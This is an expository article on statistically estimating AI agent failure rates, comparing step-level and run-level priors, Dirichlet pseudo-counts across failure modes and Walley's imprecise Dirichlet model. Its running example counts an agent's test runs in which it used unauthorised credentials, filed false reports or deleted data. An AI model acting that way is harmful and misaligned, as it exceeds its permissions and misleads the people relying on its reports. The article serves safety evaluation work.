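The prior explains the difference. A uniform prior on each step implies a 1/2 chance of passing it, so the first run of ten independent steps has only a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of succeeding. Few people would test an agent they expected to be that bad. In pseudo-count terms, the step-level analysis adds ten imaginary failures, one for each step, while the whole-run analysis adds one.

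| Prior | Chance that the first run is clean | Chance of failure after 500 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the whole run | 50% | 0.20% |
| Uniform on one rate shared by ten steps | 9% | 0.20% |
| Uniform on each of ten separate rates | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The problem here comes from treating the steps as unrelated, not from counting them. If all ten steps share one failure rate, the 5,000 clean steps are all evidence about it, but if the rates are unrelated, each must be estimated from 500 trials, and a clean record at nine steps doesn't lower the estimate for the tenth. In practice, an agent that is careful about permissions at one step is probably careful at others, so fully independent priors are hard to defend.

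A uniform prior on the whole run is not neutral either. If a customer chains two runs into one job, a uniform prior on the job conflicts with a uniform prior on each run, for the same reason.

### When the two levels agree

Reliability engineers met this conflict long before anyone tested AI agents. A rocket is largely a series system, meaning it works only if every part works, and engineers can update their estimates part by part or for the whole launch. Philipson (1996), in *The failure of Bayes system reliability inference*, pointed out that the two approaches generally give inconsistent results and called this a fundamental breakdown of the usual Bayesian method. Others considered it only a modelling error. Philipson (2008), in *The “Bayesian Anomaly” and Its Practical Mitigation*, offered a procedure for space launch vehicles that reconciles the means and variances at the two levels,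 but accepted that the problem could not be removed entirely.

Philipson's anomaly is a narrower problem than the gap between 0.2% and 2.0%. It appears even when two analysts start from the same priors. One updates each part's prior with that part's results, then combines the parts. The other combines the priors into a prior for the whole system, then updates it with the system's results.

These two routes agree when no runs fail, because every step in a clean run succeeded and recording only the run's outcome loses no information. With ten separate uniform priors, both routes give 2.0% for the clean variant. The gap between 0.2% and 2.0% therefore comes entirely from the choice of prior, which an analyst can settle by asking which prior is more believable. Once a run fails, the two routes can give different estimates, because the run-level record no longer shows which step went wrong.

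*Aggregation in Decision Problems* (Azaiez, 2009) gives the example of a consulting firm that accepts a request only if four experts approve it in turn. Each expert's approval rate has its own prior, and the firm has accepted two of its last six requests. The firm-level analysis gives a 22.4% chance that the next request will be accepted. The expert-level analysis can give anything from 19.1% to 26.7%, depending on which experts rejected the other four. If the firm only considers requests with at least a 25% chance of acceptance, the level of analysis could change whether it considers the next one.

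Perfect aggregation is the name for the case where the two levels always agree. Azaiez, drawing on earlier work with Vicki Bier, states the exact condition for steps tried in sequence. Each step's success rate must have a beta prior, a standard family in which c counts imaginary successes and d imaginary failures, and the counts must satisfy

c_i = c_(i+1) + d_(i+1).

Imaginary runs, like real ones, should reach step 2 only by succeeding at step 1, so the number of imaginary successes at step 1 must equal the number of imaginary trials at step 2. Separate uniform priors break this condition because they give every step two imaginary trials but only one imaginary success.

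For ten steps, the condition holds if every step has 0.1 of an imaginary failure and the imaginary successes fall from 1.9 at the first step to 1.0 at the last. The ten priors then combine into a uniform prior on the whole run, and after 500 clean runs the step-level and run-level calculations both give a failure rate of 1/502 for the run. An analyst can keep separate rates for the steps without getting the tenfold increase if the steps share one imaginary failure. Adding an eleventh step means changing the other priors.

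Azaiez calls perfect aggregation nearly impossible, because real priors will seldom meet such an exact condition. Azaiez and Bier (1996), in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, describe the resulting dilemma: analysing the system as a whole takes few resources but may mislead, while analysing its components is more accurate but may take too many. Analysing components is often easier for AI agents, because a transcript can show where a run went wrong. If the company kept only final outcomes, it can still fit a step-by-step model to them, using a simulation method like the one Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes for engineers with only system-level data.

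### Does each step carry the same risk?

Multiplying step rates together also assumes that a step is equally risky in a short task and a long one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple version of this idea, using tests by the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human needs for it, and suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each human-minute if it has not failed already. Its success rate then halves with every additional half-life h:

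P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, the risk of failure depends on the total length of the work, however it is divided. Sixty minutes of work carries the same risk as one task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as a twenty-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate. METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model in the data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. From that figure, Ord's formula predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

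Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans, and it was significantly below 1 for every model. The choice of curve matters most at the very high success rates that much useful work requires. Hamilton's curve puts the task length for 99% success at one twentieth of the length implied by METR's curve, and the data cannot show which is right.

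Even the falling hazard may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% per minute. By the thirtieth minute, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving attempts is 1.5%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that no curve of success against task length, in either of the forms used for METR's data, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

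Repeated runs of the same task can help separate hard tasks from rising risk, but only if a long task's early steps are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving the open model Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model attempted each chain eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further preregistered experiments found the same effect, including one on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed most to the effect.

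Multiplying short-task success rates can greatly overestimate success on longer tasks. Squaring the short-task success rate predicts that about 76% of the 48-step runs would be entirely correct, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than 22% were. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh 24-step task, with the correct starting value, errors fell back to roughly their short-task level. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing real work. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that the risk of failure per step stays the same in longer runs without checking a sample of them.

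### Repeated attempts and new prompts

A similar question arises with prompts, because four correct answers could come from one prompt tried four times or from four prompts tried once each. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each.

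Kelly and colleagues expected models to score lower on families than on single tries, since one error in 16 attempts fails a family. The models did much better than independent errors would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and passed 92.4% of families, whereas it would have passed only about 70% (0.978^16) if its errors had been independent.

The difference comes mainly from repeated attempts at the same prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. Astra was right on all four attempts for 97.5% of prompts, barely below its single-attempt score. Different prompts in a family behaved much more like independent trials. If they were fully independent, Astra would pass about 90% of families (0.975^4). An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from a new prompt than from another attempt at an old one, even when the new prompt is only a slight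 variation.

The same test gives Astra a failure rate of 2.2% per attempt, 2.5% per prompt or 7.6% per family. The choice of unit also changes the gap between models: Claude Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 percentage points when scored by attempt and by 29.4 when scored by family. None of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development. The family score also doesn't apply to every job with 16 parts. If a job consists of 16 unrelated prompts, each as hard as those in the test, Astra should complete it without an error about 70% of the time, not the 92% it achieves on families.

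## Setting prior weights when failures are split into kinds

Giving each of ten steps its own uniform prior made the clean variant's estimated failure rate ten times higher, because each prior added an imaginary failure. Splitting failures into modes can raise the estimate in the same way, even when everyone agrees that the run is the unit. If four of the agent's 500 runs failed, an analyst who lists twenty failure modes can report a failure rate more than four times as high as an analyst who lists one.

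### One pseudo-count for each failure mode

The rule of succession covers two outcomes. To cover more, analysts usually use a Dirichlet prior, which gives each category i a pseudo-count α_i. Let category 0 be a clean run, let categories 1 to k be failure modes, and let θ_i be the unknown probability that a run falls in category i. The prior density is proportional to

θ_0^(α_0−1) × θ_1^(α_1−1) × … × θ_k^(α_k−1).

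If x_i of the n runs fell in category i, the likelihood is proportional to θ_0^(x_0) × … × θ_k^(x_k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with x_i + α_i in place of α_i. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, compares the pseudo-counts to counters that go up by one with each observation. The probability that the next run falls in category i is the posterior mean of θ_i:

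(x_i + α_i) ÷ (n + α_0 + … + α_k).

If every pseudo-count is 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that every combination of probabilities is equally plausible at the start. Adding up the k failure modes, which contain s failures in all, gives the chance that the next run fails:

(s + k) ÷ (n + k + 1).

With k = 1 this is Laplace's rule. As k grows, the estimate rises even though the record stays the same.

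| Failure modes listed | Before any test | Four failures in 500 | No failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

With twenty failure modes, the prior adds five imaginary failures for every real one the agent had. The analyst has also assumed, probably unintentionally, that the first run had a 95% chance of failing.

Splitting the clean runs lowers the estimate instead. With one failure mode and twenty kinds of clean run, such as fast, slow and verbose ones, the chance that the first run fails drops from 50% to under 5%. After 500 runs, though, the agent's estimated failure rate is 5/521, or 0.96%, barely below the original 1.0%. The change is small because the extra pseudo-counts are added to 496 clean runs, and adding as many to the four failures would change the estimate far more.

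A longer list is sometimes a good reason to expect more failures. If testers realise that the agent can leak data in a way nobody had considered, they have learned something about the agent, and they may have to relabel some runs they had counted as clean. But they learn nothing new about how often the agent fails when they divide "unauthorised credentials" into passwords, access keys and session tokens, yet the formula raises the estimate in both cases.

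### The same prior in a published evaluation method

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a method for evaluating language models that puts one pseudo-count on every category. They try twelve ways of sorting answers to mathematics questions, each with three to eight categories. One scheme has a single category for correct answers and three for wrong or invalid ones, so the prior chance of a correct answer is 1/4. Another has six categories, four of which divide correct answers by length and confidence, and this raises the prior chance to 2/3.

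Suppose a model answers every question correctly in five trials per question. The estimated chance of a correct answer is 6/9, or 67%, under the scheme with one correct category, and 9/11, or 82%, under the scheme with four. More trials per question narrow this gap. With 80 trials, all correct, the estimates are 96% and 98%. Adding questions doesn't narrow it, because the method applies the prior to each question separately.

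Hariri and colleagues prove that the uniform prior cannot change the ranking of models tested with the same scheme and number of trials. If a is a model's ordinary average score, N the number of trials per question and C + 1 the number of categories, the estimate is

A + a × N ÷ (N + C + 1),

where A is the same for every model. The model with the higher average therefore always has the higher estimate. That is enough for a leaderboard, but not for a company that wants to know whether its failure rate is below 1%.

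### Jeffreys, Perks and Haldane

Statisticians have proposed several other pseudo-counts for an analyst with no relevant knowledge. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. His rule gives each category half a pseudo-count, whether there are two categories or more, so the total grows with the number of categories. The rule protects against a change of scale but was not designed to protect against a change of categories.

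Wilfred Perks, a British actuary, proposed weights that add up to one pseudo-count, shared equally among all the categories. J. B. S. Haldane, who also proposed giving some probability to "never fails", is associated with a prior that has no pseudo-counts at all. For the agent's four failures in 500 runs, the four priors give these estimates:

| Prior | Pseudo-count per category | One failure mode | Twenty failure modes |
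|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Perks | 1/(k+1) | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, use an extreme example to argue against Jeffreys's rule for long lists of categories. The example has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's rule adds 500 pseudo-counts in total, so the two categories that contain all the data get a combined probability of only 0.8%. The uniform prior gives them about 0.5%, and Perks's weights give them 75%.

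Berger and colleagues arrived at almost the same weights as Perks using a different method. They looked for a single pseudo-count to use for every category, choosing the value whose results were closest, on average, to those of a prior designed for each category alone. The best value was about 0.8 divided by the number of categories at every sample size they tried, and they recommend rounding the 0.8 up to 1.

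But a prior that works well for each failure mode separately can still be a poor prior for their total. Perks's weights add up to less than one imaginary failure, so the agent's estimate hardly moves. With twenty failure modes and one clean category, though, the starting assumption is still that the first run has a 95% chance of failing. For the clean variant, the estimate nearly doubles, from 0.10% to 0.19%, as the list grows from one mode to twenty.

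Bernard notes that only Haldane's prior, of these, is unaffected by splitting or merging categories, because its estimate is the observed frequency, which is 0% for the clean variant. After a single observation, it gives the observed category a 100% chance of occurring again. Bernard calls it "too data-glued" and concludes that it does not give a reasonable account of uncertainty.

No choice of equal weights can avoid this problem. If all categories start with equal probability, the prior probability of failure is 1/2 with one failure mode and 3/4 with three. A prior that gives failure the same probability under both lists must weight some categories unequally. Haldane's prior avoids the problem only because it has no pseudo-counts and so gives no probabilities before the data arrive. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under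 exchangeability*, point out that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive prediction can also depend strongly on the number of categories. An analyst can instead use a set of priors and report a range, but one who wants a single number has to give up equal weights.

### What happens when categories merge

A property of the Dirichlet distribution shows which unequal weights to use. Merging two categories with pseudo-counts α_1 and α_2 gives another Dirichlet distribution, in which the merged category has pseudo-count α_1 + α_2.

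To prove this, let t = θ_1 + θ_2 be the probability of the merged category, and let u be the share of it that belongs to category 1. Then θ_1 = ut and θ_2 = (1−u)t. The part of the density that involves these two categories is

θ_1^(α_1−1) × θ_2^(α_2−1) = t^(α_1+α_2−2) × u^(α_1−1) × (1−u)^(α_2−1).

Changing variables from θ_1 and θ_2 to t and u multiplies this by t. The power of t becomes α_1 + α_2 − 1, the same power that a Dirichlet distribution has for a category with pseudo-count α_1 + α_2. The rest depends only on u, so integrating over u from 0 to 1 leaves a constant. The same step can be repeated to merge more categories.

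We can now merge all the failure modes. Let F be their total pseudo-count and G the pseudo-count of clean runs. The chance that the next run fails is

(s + F) ÷ (n + F + G),

in which the number of failure modes does not appear. The proof also shows that u and t are independent under the prior. Learning how failures divide between modes therefore doesn't change the estimate of how often the agent fails, once the total number of failures is known.

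### Fixing the total first

A Bayesian analyst can therefore answer the complaint about long lists by choosing F and G first and then dividing F among the failure modes. With F = G = 1, each mode gets a third of a pseudo-count if there are three modes, or a twentieth if there are twenty. The agent's estimate is then 1.0% and the clean variant's is 0.2%, however many modes are listed. On this view, the 4.6% is not a paradox, because the analyst had changed the prior on failure from one pseudo-count to twenty.

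When Bowyer and colleagues compare two models on the same questions, they first put a uniform prior on each model's accuracy, then use a separate correlation for the models' tendency to succeed on the same questions. Each question has four possible outcomes: both models are right, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. One pseudo-count on each outcome would have given each accuracy two pseudo-counts for success and two for failure, because pseudo-counts add when outcomes are merged. That prior makes accuracies near 50% more plausible than those near 0% or 100%, which an analyst who wanted a neutral starting point would not have intended.

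The reply is correct but gives no source for F and G. One source is the record of an earlier version. If the company counts the original agent's 500 runs in full when it assesses the clean variant, the estimate is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If it counts each old run as a tenth of a run, because the variant is a different system, the estimate is 0.4/550, or 0.07%.

Hariri and colleagues tested this kind of borrowing on simulated models. Old results improved the ranking of updated models when there were few new trials. But with 16 old trials per question, the ranking eventually became less accurate than the one based on the uniform prior. They leave to future work the practical question of how much to borrow.

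The analyst must also decide whether to fix the prior for the headline failure rate or for an individual mode. Fixing it for the headline rate stops that rate from depending on the partition, but the estimates for individual modes then depend on it. Suppose a customer cares mainly about data deletion, which neither the agent nor the variant has done in 500 runs. With F = G = 1, the chance of deletion on the next run is 0.07% if deletion is one of three equally weighted modes and 0.01% if it is one of twenty. An analyst who instead starts with a uniform prior on deletion alone, with every other outcome in one category, gets 0.2%.

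An analyst can avoid part of this problem by dividing weights down a tree. If the analyst splits the credentials category into three, the new categories should share its third of a pseudo-count, and deletion should keep its own third. But the result still depends on how the tree is arranged. If the analyst first divides the weight equally between security and honesty, and then divides security's half equally between credentials and deletion, deletion gets a quarter instead of a third.

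An analyst also cannot use a uniform prior at every level. A uniform prior on one category requires one pseudo-count for that category and one for all the others combined, and all categories can meet this requirement only when there are two of them. It makes sense to fix the prior at the level the decision depends on, so the company might fix it on the headline rate when deciding on a general release, while the customer fixes it on the deletion rate.

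### Learning the weights from the data

An analyst can estimate the pseudo-counts from the results instead of choosing them in advance. A hierarchical prior does this by treating the categories' rates as draws from a shared distribution whose parameters are also unknown. If most categories turn out to have low failure rates, the shared distribution shifts towards low rates, and so do the estimates for categories with little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

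Berger and colleagues apply the idea to the Dirichlet prior, giving every category the same unknown pseudo-count. In their example with 1,000 categories and three observations, the data are most probable when the pseudo-counts add up to about 1.4, far below the uniform prior's total of 1,000. They also show that as the number of categories grows very large, the pseudo-count for each shrinks in proportion, so the total approaches a fixed value.

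The same calculation works well on the agent's record. If we choose the pseudo-count that makes the record most probable, the estimated failure rate is 0.84% with one failure mode and 0.86% with twenty. But the clean variant's record is most probable when the pseudo-count is zero, which gives Haldane's estimate of 0% again. Berger and colleagues warn about this case. An analyst can avoid this problem by averaging over many possible pseudo-counts instead of picking the best one, but then the estimate depends on a prior for the pseudo-count.

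Most hierarchical models in AI evaluation pool across tasks, questions or subject areas, not across kinds of failure. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a shared distribution to the success rates of all the questions in a benchmark. They used five trials per question to predict measures of performance over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed, and checked the predictions against 80 recorded trials. On a collection with 3,600 questions, estimates that treated each question separately had an average error of 13.7 percentage points, and the shared distribution reduced it to 1.4. On a collection with 30 questions, the error fell from 12.9 to 4.8. Once there were as many trials as attempts to predict, standard direct estimates did better.

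The larger gain came with far more questions, though question difficulty and the models tested also differed. A shared distribution is easier to estimate from thousands of rates than from a few, so an analyst would learn very little from pooling the agent's three failure modes. The modes may also be too different to pool, since a low rate of false reports is weak evidence about the rate of data deletion.

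*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a hierarchical method developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails 53% of 1,257 coding questions and 16% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives a failure rate of about 22%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is roughly a third, halfway between the rates for the two domains. Both figures are legitimate, but the pooled rate describes a typical question, while the hierarchical estimate describes a typical domain.

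How the questions are grouped still affects the hierarchical estimate. The reasoning domain consists of two benchmarks. If the analysts had treated them as separate domains, and the model had failed about 16% of the questions in each, the overall estimate would have dropped to just over a quarter.

A hierarchical model also needs a prior for how much the groups differ. Luettgau and colleagues use one that assumes typical differences of around 0.1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), but the two domains turned out to differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but with twenty answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together.

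Evaluators can check whether pooling helps by comparing how well models predict results left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) selects a model that pools across five laboratory tasks over models that treat them separately on this basis. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead gives every prompt an independent prior, because modelling the links between prompts would require more assumptions and computation. With independent priors, however, finding no failures on 499 prompts does not lower the estimate for the next one. The independent approach may still be more common, since *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models of the *HiBayES* type as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

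### How much data removes the effect

With enough runs, the pseudo-counts stop mattering. If f is the observed failure rate, the gap between the estimates for one failure mode and for twenty, with one pseudo-count per category, is approximately

19 × (1 − f) ÷ n.

At the agent's observed rate of 0.8%, it takes about 19,000 runs for the gap to fall to 0.1 percentage points, 38 times as many as in the company's test. Jeffreys's rule requires about half as many runs because its pseudo-counts are half as large. With Perks's weights, the gap is already below 0.1 points at 500 runs.

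| Runs, with 0.8% failing | One failure mode | Twenty failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00% | 4.61% |
| 5,000 | 0.82% | 1.19% |
| 19,000 | 0.81% | 0.90% |
| 100,000 | 0.80% | 0.82% |

A gap of 0.1 percentage points is small for an agent that fails in 0.8% of runs, but it is 100 times the failure rate of an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs. For rare failures, the ratio of the two estimates is more useful. It is close to (s + 20) ÷ (s + 1), where s is the number of failures recorded. The estimates come within 10% of each other after about 190 failures, which takes about 24,000 runs at a failure rate of 0.8% and 19 million at one in 100,000.

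If the test records no failures, the ratio between the two estimates never shrinks. After 19,000 runs without a failure, the shorter list gives an estimated failure rate of 0.005% and the longer list gives 0.105%, still about twenty times as high.

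## Reporting a range that does not change with the categories

An analyst who uses a single prior must choose how much weight to give failure, and a record with no failures does little to correct a bad choice. The analyst can avoid this choice by updating many priors on the same data and reporting the lowest and highest estimates. The statistician Peter Walley found a set of priors for which those two estimates stay the same however finely anyone divides the failures.

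### A bag of marbles

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, illustrates the problem using a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws six marbles (blue, green, blue, blue, green, red) and wants to know the probability that the next is red. Nobody knows which colours are in the bag, so there is no obvious list of outcomes over which to spread a prior.

With one pseudo-count per category, the estimated chance that the next marble is red is 2/8, or 25%, if the categories are "red" and "not red". It is 2/10, or 20%, if they are red, blue, green and "other". If the analyst divides red into ten shades and leaves everything else in one category, the chance of drawing some shade of red rises to 11/17, or 65%.

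Walley argues for the representation invariance principle, under which an inference about an event must be the same whichever categories the analyst uses to describe the event and the data. The principle applies only once the event is defined, so it cannot help two analysts who disagree about whether a blocked attempt is a failure.

### Every way of placing the prior weight

Walley's method is called the imprecise Dirichlet model, and it starts from ordinary Dirichlet priors. Let s be the total number of pseudo-counts, and let t be the share of them that falls on the event of interest. If the event occurred a times in n trials, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is

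(a + st) ÷ (n + s).

An analyst with a single prior would have to choose t. Walley fixes s and allows every t between 0 and 1, which gives a whole set of priors. Bayes' rule turns each one into a posterior with its own estimate, and the estimate rises steadily with t. The limits, as t approaches 0 and 1, are the lower and upper probabilities:

a ÷ (n + s) and (a + s) ÷ (n + s).

We can think of s as a number of extra runs whose results nobody has seen. The lower probability treats all of them as clean and the upper probability treats all of them as failures. With s = 2, the chance that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8. For the agent, the same formula gives these ranges:

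| Event on the next run, s = 2 | Times seen in 500 runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised credentials | 3 | 0.60% to 1.00% |
| False report | 1 | 0.20% to 0.60% |
| Data deletion | 0 | 0% to 0.40% |
| Any completed violation | 4 | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Any completed violation, clean variant | 0 | 0% to 0.40% |

The range for any completed violation would be the same with one failure mode or twenty. With one pseudo-count per category, the agent's estimate rose from 1.0% with one failure mode to 4.6% with twenty.

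The upper limits for the three separate modes add up to 2.00%, well above the upper limit of 1.20% for any violation. Each mode's limit assigns both imaginary failures to that mode, so the sum counts them three times. An analyst who wants a range for the total therefore has to calculate it from the total count.

### Why splitting leaves the range alone

Suppose the analyst splits "unauthorised credentials" into passwords, access keys and session tokens. A prior on the longer list spreads the same s pseudo-counts over more categories. If we merge the three new categories, their pseudo-counts add, as in any Dirichlet prior, and we get a prior on the shorter list. Any prior on the shorter list also becomes a prior on the longer one if we divide the credentials pseudo-counts among the three. Failure can therefore have any number of pseudo-counts between 0 and s under either list, so both lists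 give the same lowest and highest estimates.

Bernard connects Walley's range with the weights that Perks proposed, in which all the categories share one pseudo-count equally. Failure's share of that pseudo-count depends on the proportion of categories that are failures. An analyst who can split failures and clean runs without limit can push the share as close to 0 or 1 as they like, so the estimates fill the range from a/(n+1) to (a+1)/(n+1). This is the range given by the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. Walley's range can therefore be read as all the estimates that analysts using Perks's weights could have reached from the same record. With the uniform prior or Jeffreys's rule, splitting the categories without limit fills the whole range from 0 to 1, because the total weight grows with the number of categories.

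### What the range costs

Before any test, a and n are both zero, and the model's range for the chance of failure is 0 to 1. The lower limit stays at zero until the first failure. If 500 runs produce no failures, a reader could fairly object that a lower limit of zero is too little to learn from them.

The complaint applies far beyond Walley's model. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur combine his principle with the symmetry requirement that swapping the names of the categories should make no difference to someone who knows nothing that distinguishes them. They call the combination representation insensitivity, and prove that any consistent method with this property assigns a lower probability of zero to an event that has never occurred.

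If the method gave every unseen event a lower probability of at least c, then the probability that one of m unseen, mutually exclusive categories occurs would be at least mc. That probability cannot exceed 1, but the analyst can make m as large as they like by splitting categories, so c must be zero. No single prior can therefore have the property, because it would have to give every category a probability of zero before the first observation.

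The Bayesian treatment kept the agent's headline rate stable by fixing the total weight on failure. That is consistent with this result, because giving failure its own pseudo-count breaks the symmetry. An analyst who has good grounds for treating failures and clean runs differently, such as the record of an earlier version, should use them. Without such grounds, the lower limit is zero, and 500 clean runs are compatible with an agent that never fails.

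Comparing ranges can also leave a decision unresolved. The variant's range lies entirely below the original agent's, so the company can prefer the variant. But if a second variant had passed 1,000 runs without a failure, its range would be 0% to 0.20%. That overlaps the first variant's range of 0% to 0.40%, so the ranges alone would not show which of the two is safer.

The analyst also has to choose s, since the data do not determine it. The width of the range is s/(n+s), so a larger s makes the range narrow more slowly, and it takes s observations to reach a width of one half. With s close to zero, the model returns the observed frequency, and with a very large s, the data barely narrow the range. For the clean variant, the upper limit is 0.20% with s = 1, 0.40% with s = 2 and 1.96% with s = 10.

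The usual recommendation is to set s to 1 or 2, and Bernard gives some reasons. Setting s = 1 is enough to include the estimates from Perks's weights, and it reproduces the confidence limits for the next observation that Thatcher derived in 1964 without a prior. Some problems with many categories favour s = 2. Including the uniform prior as well would require s to be at least the number of categories, which would make the range depend on the list again. Bernard considered the choice of s unsettled in 2006. Still, changing s from 1 to 2 changes the variant's upper limit by a factor of two, whereas moving from one failure mode to twenty changed its estimate by a factor of nineteen. Readers can also easily see which s was used and recalculate the range with another value.

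The range can be narrow for the next run and still be wide for other questions about the agent. Bernard considers an event that never occurred in 100 trials and asks how probable it is that its true rate exceeds one in a thousand. With s = 1, the probability ranges from 0% to 90.5%. For the clean variant after 500 runs, it ranges from 0% to 61% with s = 1 and from 0% to 91% with s = 2. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs will often pass 500, so 500 passes are little evidence of whether the true rate is above or below that figure. Bernard uses such cases to argue against the common claim that all reasonable priors agree once the sample is large. The 0.40% upper limit for the next run is therefore of very little use to a company that must show a failure rate below 0.1%.

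### When the judge can be wrong

So far every label has been correct. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, ask what happens when the observer sometimes puts a trial in the wrong category. They assume that each true category has a known chance of getting each label, and they apply the imprecise Dirichlet model to the true categories, which nobody sees directly. Their theorem has three parts, and it holds for any number of trials:

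- If every true category has some chance of getting every label, the range for each category is 0 to 1.
- The upper probability of a category is below 1 if and only if the data contain a label which that category can never get.
- The lower probability of a category is above 0 if and only if the data contain a label which that category can get and no other category can.

Almost every real judge misses some failures and raises some false alarms, so the first part applies. The agent's range is therefore 0% to 100% after 500 runs, and it would be the same after a million, whether the judge errs once in ten runs or once in a billion.

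The other two parts treat the two kinds of error separately. If the judge never raises a false alarm, every flagged run is a real failure, and the agent's lower limit is at least 0.80%. If the judge never misses a failure, the 496 runs it passed are clean, and the upper limit is at most 1.20%. Having people read every flagged run can therefore protect the lower limit, if they make no mistakes, but not the upper limit, which is the one that matters for a clean record.

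This happens because of the most extreme priors in the set. An analyst who is almost certain, before testing, that every run fails will treat a pass from the judge as a missed failure, since a miss is possible and a clean run seems next to impossible. For any finite record, the set contains a prior extreme enough to explain every pass this way. The analyst would have to reconsider only if a run got a label that a failure could never get.

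Piatti and colleagues use a two-category example to show how extreme such a prior has to be. The observer mislabels 20% of cases and reports the first category 12 times and the second 23 times. On a plot covering all the priors, the highest estimate for the first category appears to be about 34%. The estimate climbs to 100% only at the very edge, where the first category has more than 99.999% of the prior weight.

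An analyst could therefore exclude the extreme priors. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations, wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs, and passes all 500 of the variant's runs. With s = 2, excluding every prior that puts more than 99% of its weight on failure would lower the upper limit from 100% to about 0.44%, barely above the 0.40% for a perfect judge. Piatti and colleagues accept that such a restriction would work, but object that it no longer represents prior ignorance. It also makes the result depend on the categories again. Capping the weight on failure at 99% guarantees clean runs at least 1% of the weight, and if every category had the same guarantee, a list of twenty failure modes would start with at least 20% of the weight on failure. The analyst therefore has to choose one division of outcomes to which the cap applies.

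Two other approaches do not work. Putting a continuous distribution over the judge's error rates still leaves the range at 0 to 1. Applying the ordinary model to the labels and then correcting for known error rates can produce impossible numbers. For example, if a judge who is wrong 20% of the time reports no events in ten trials, even the corrected upper limit is negative.

An evaluator who reports 0% to 0.40% for the clean variant has assumed that the labels are perfect, and should say so. Under the theorem, an evaluator who starts out completely ignorant of the failure rate, and allows any possibility of labelling error in both directions, cannot learn the rate from the 500 labelled runs. The runs become informative if the evaluator adds a little outside knowledge, but that requires a judgement that somebody has to defend.

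### A range that widens with detail

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, object to the imprecise Dirichlet model on different grounds, several of which came from the discussion of Walley's paper. After one observation, the lower probability of seeing the same category again is 1/(1+s), or one third with s = 2, which seems high for so little data. The model also does not account for how varied the data are, so the upper probability of a new category is the same whether the earlier trials all fell in one category or each fell in a different one.

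Their alternative, a form of nonparametric predictive inference, has no prior and no s. It represents the unknown probabilities as a wheel in which each category occupies one unbroken segment. The n observations are lines that cut the wheel into n equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to land in any slice. Lines from the same category are next to each other. The order of the segments and their exact boundaries are unknown, so the method considers every arrangement that fits the data and reports the lowest and highest probabilities.

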